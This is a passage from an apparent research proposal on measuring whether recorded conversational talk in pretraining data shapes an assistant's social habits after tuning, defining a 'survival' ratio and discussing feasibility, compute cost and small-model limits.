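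| Talking about oneself | A user confides something, then changes the subject | Whether the reply matches the depth and lets the subject drop |

For each norm, one number would show how much of the effect survives tuning:

survival = (tuned model with talk − tuned model without) ÷ (base model with talk − base model without)

A value near 1 would mean that the training text shapes the finished assistant, and a value near 0 would mean that tuning removes its influence. The value can also be negative. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 4chan data raised toxicity by 8.1 points in the base model but lowered it by 11.4 points after preference optimisation. The ratio is therefore −1.4, and testing only the base models would have led to the wrong advice. If talk changed neither the base model nor the finished assistant, the ratio would be meaningless, but that result would suggest that web text already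 contains enough talk.

The experiment is feasible on a small scale. Existing recordings, repeated four times, would fill about 2.5% of a 20-billion-token corpus like the one Li and colleagues used. Myntti and colleagues cite evidence that this much repetition does little harm. The models Myntti and colleagues trained on five times as much text took about 11,000 GPU-hours each.

Small models, however, may not have measurable social habits. In Zhao and Hawkins's test of tact, for instance, only the largest models came close to people's choices. If a small model showed no effect, researchers would find it hard to tell whether talk doesn't matter or the model was too weak to benefit. They could instead continue pretraining two copies of a large open base model, one on recorded talk and the other on the same amount of web text. This would show whether more talk helps an already trained model,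 but not whether its absence caused the habits in the first place.
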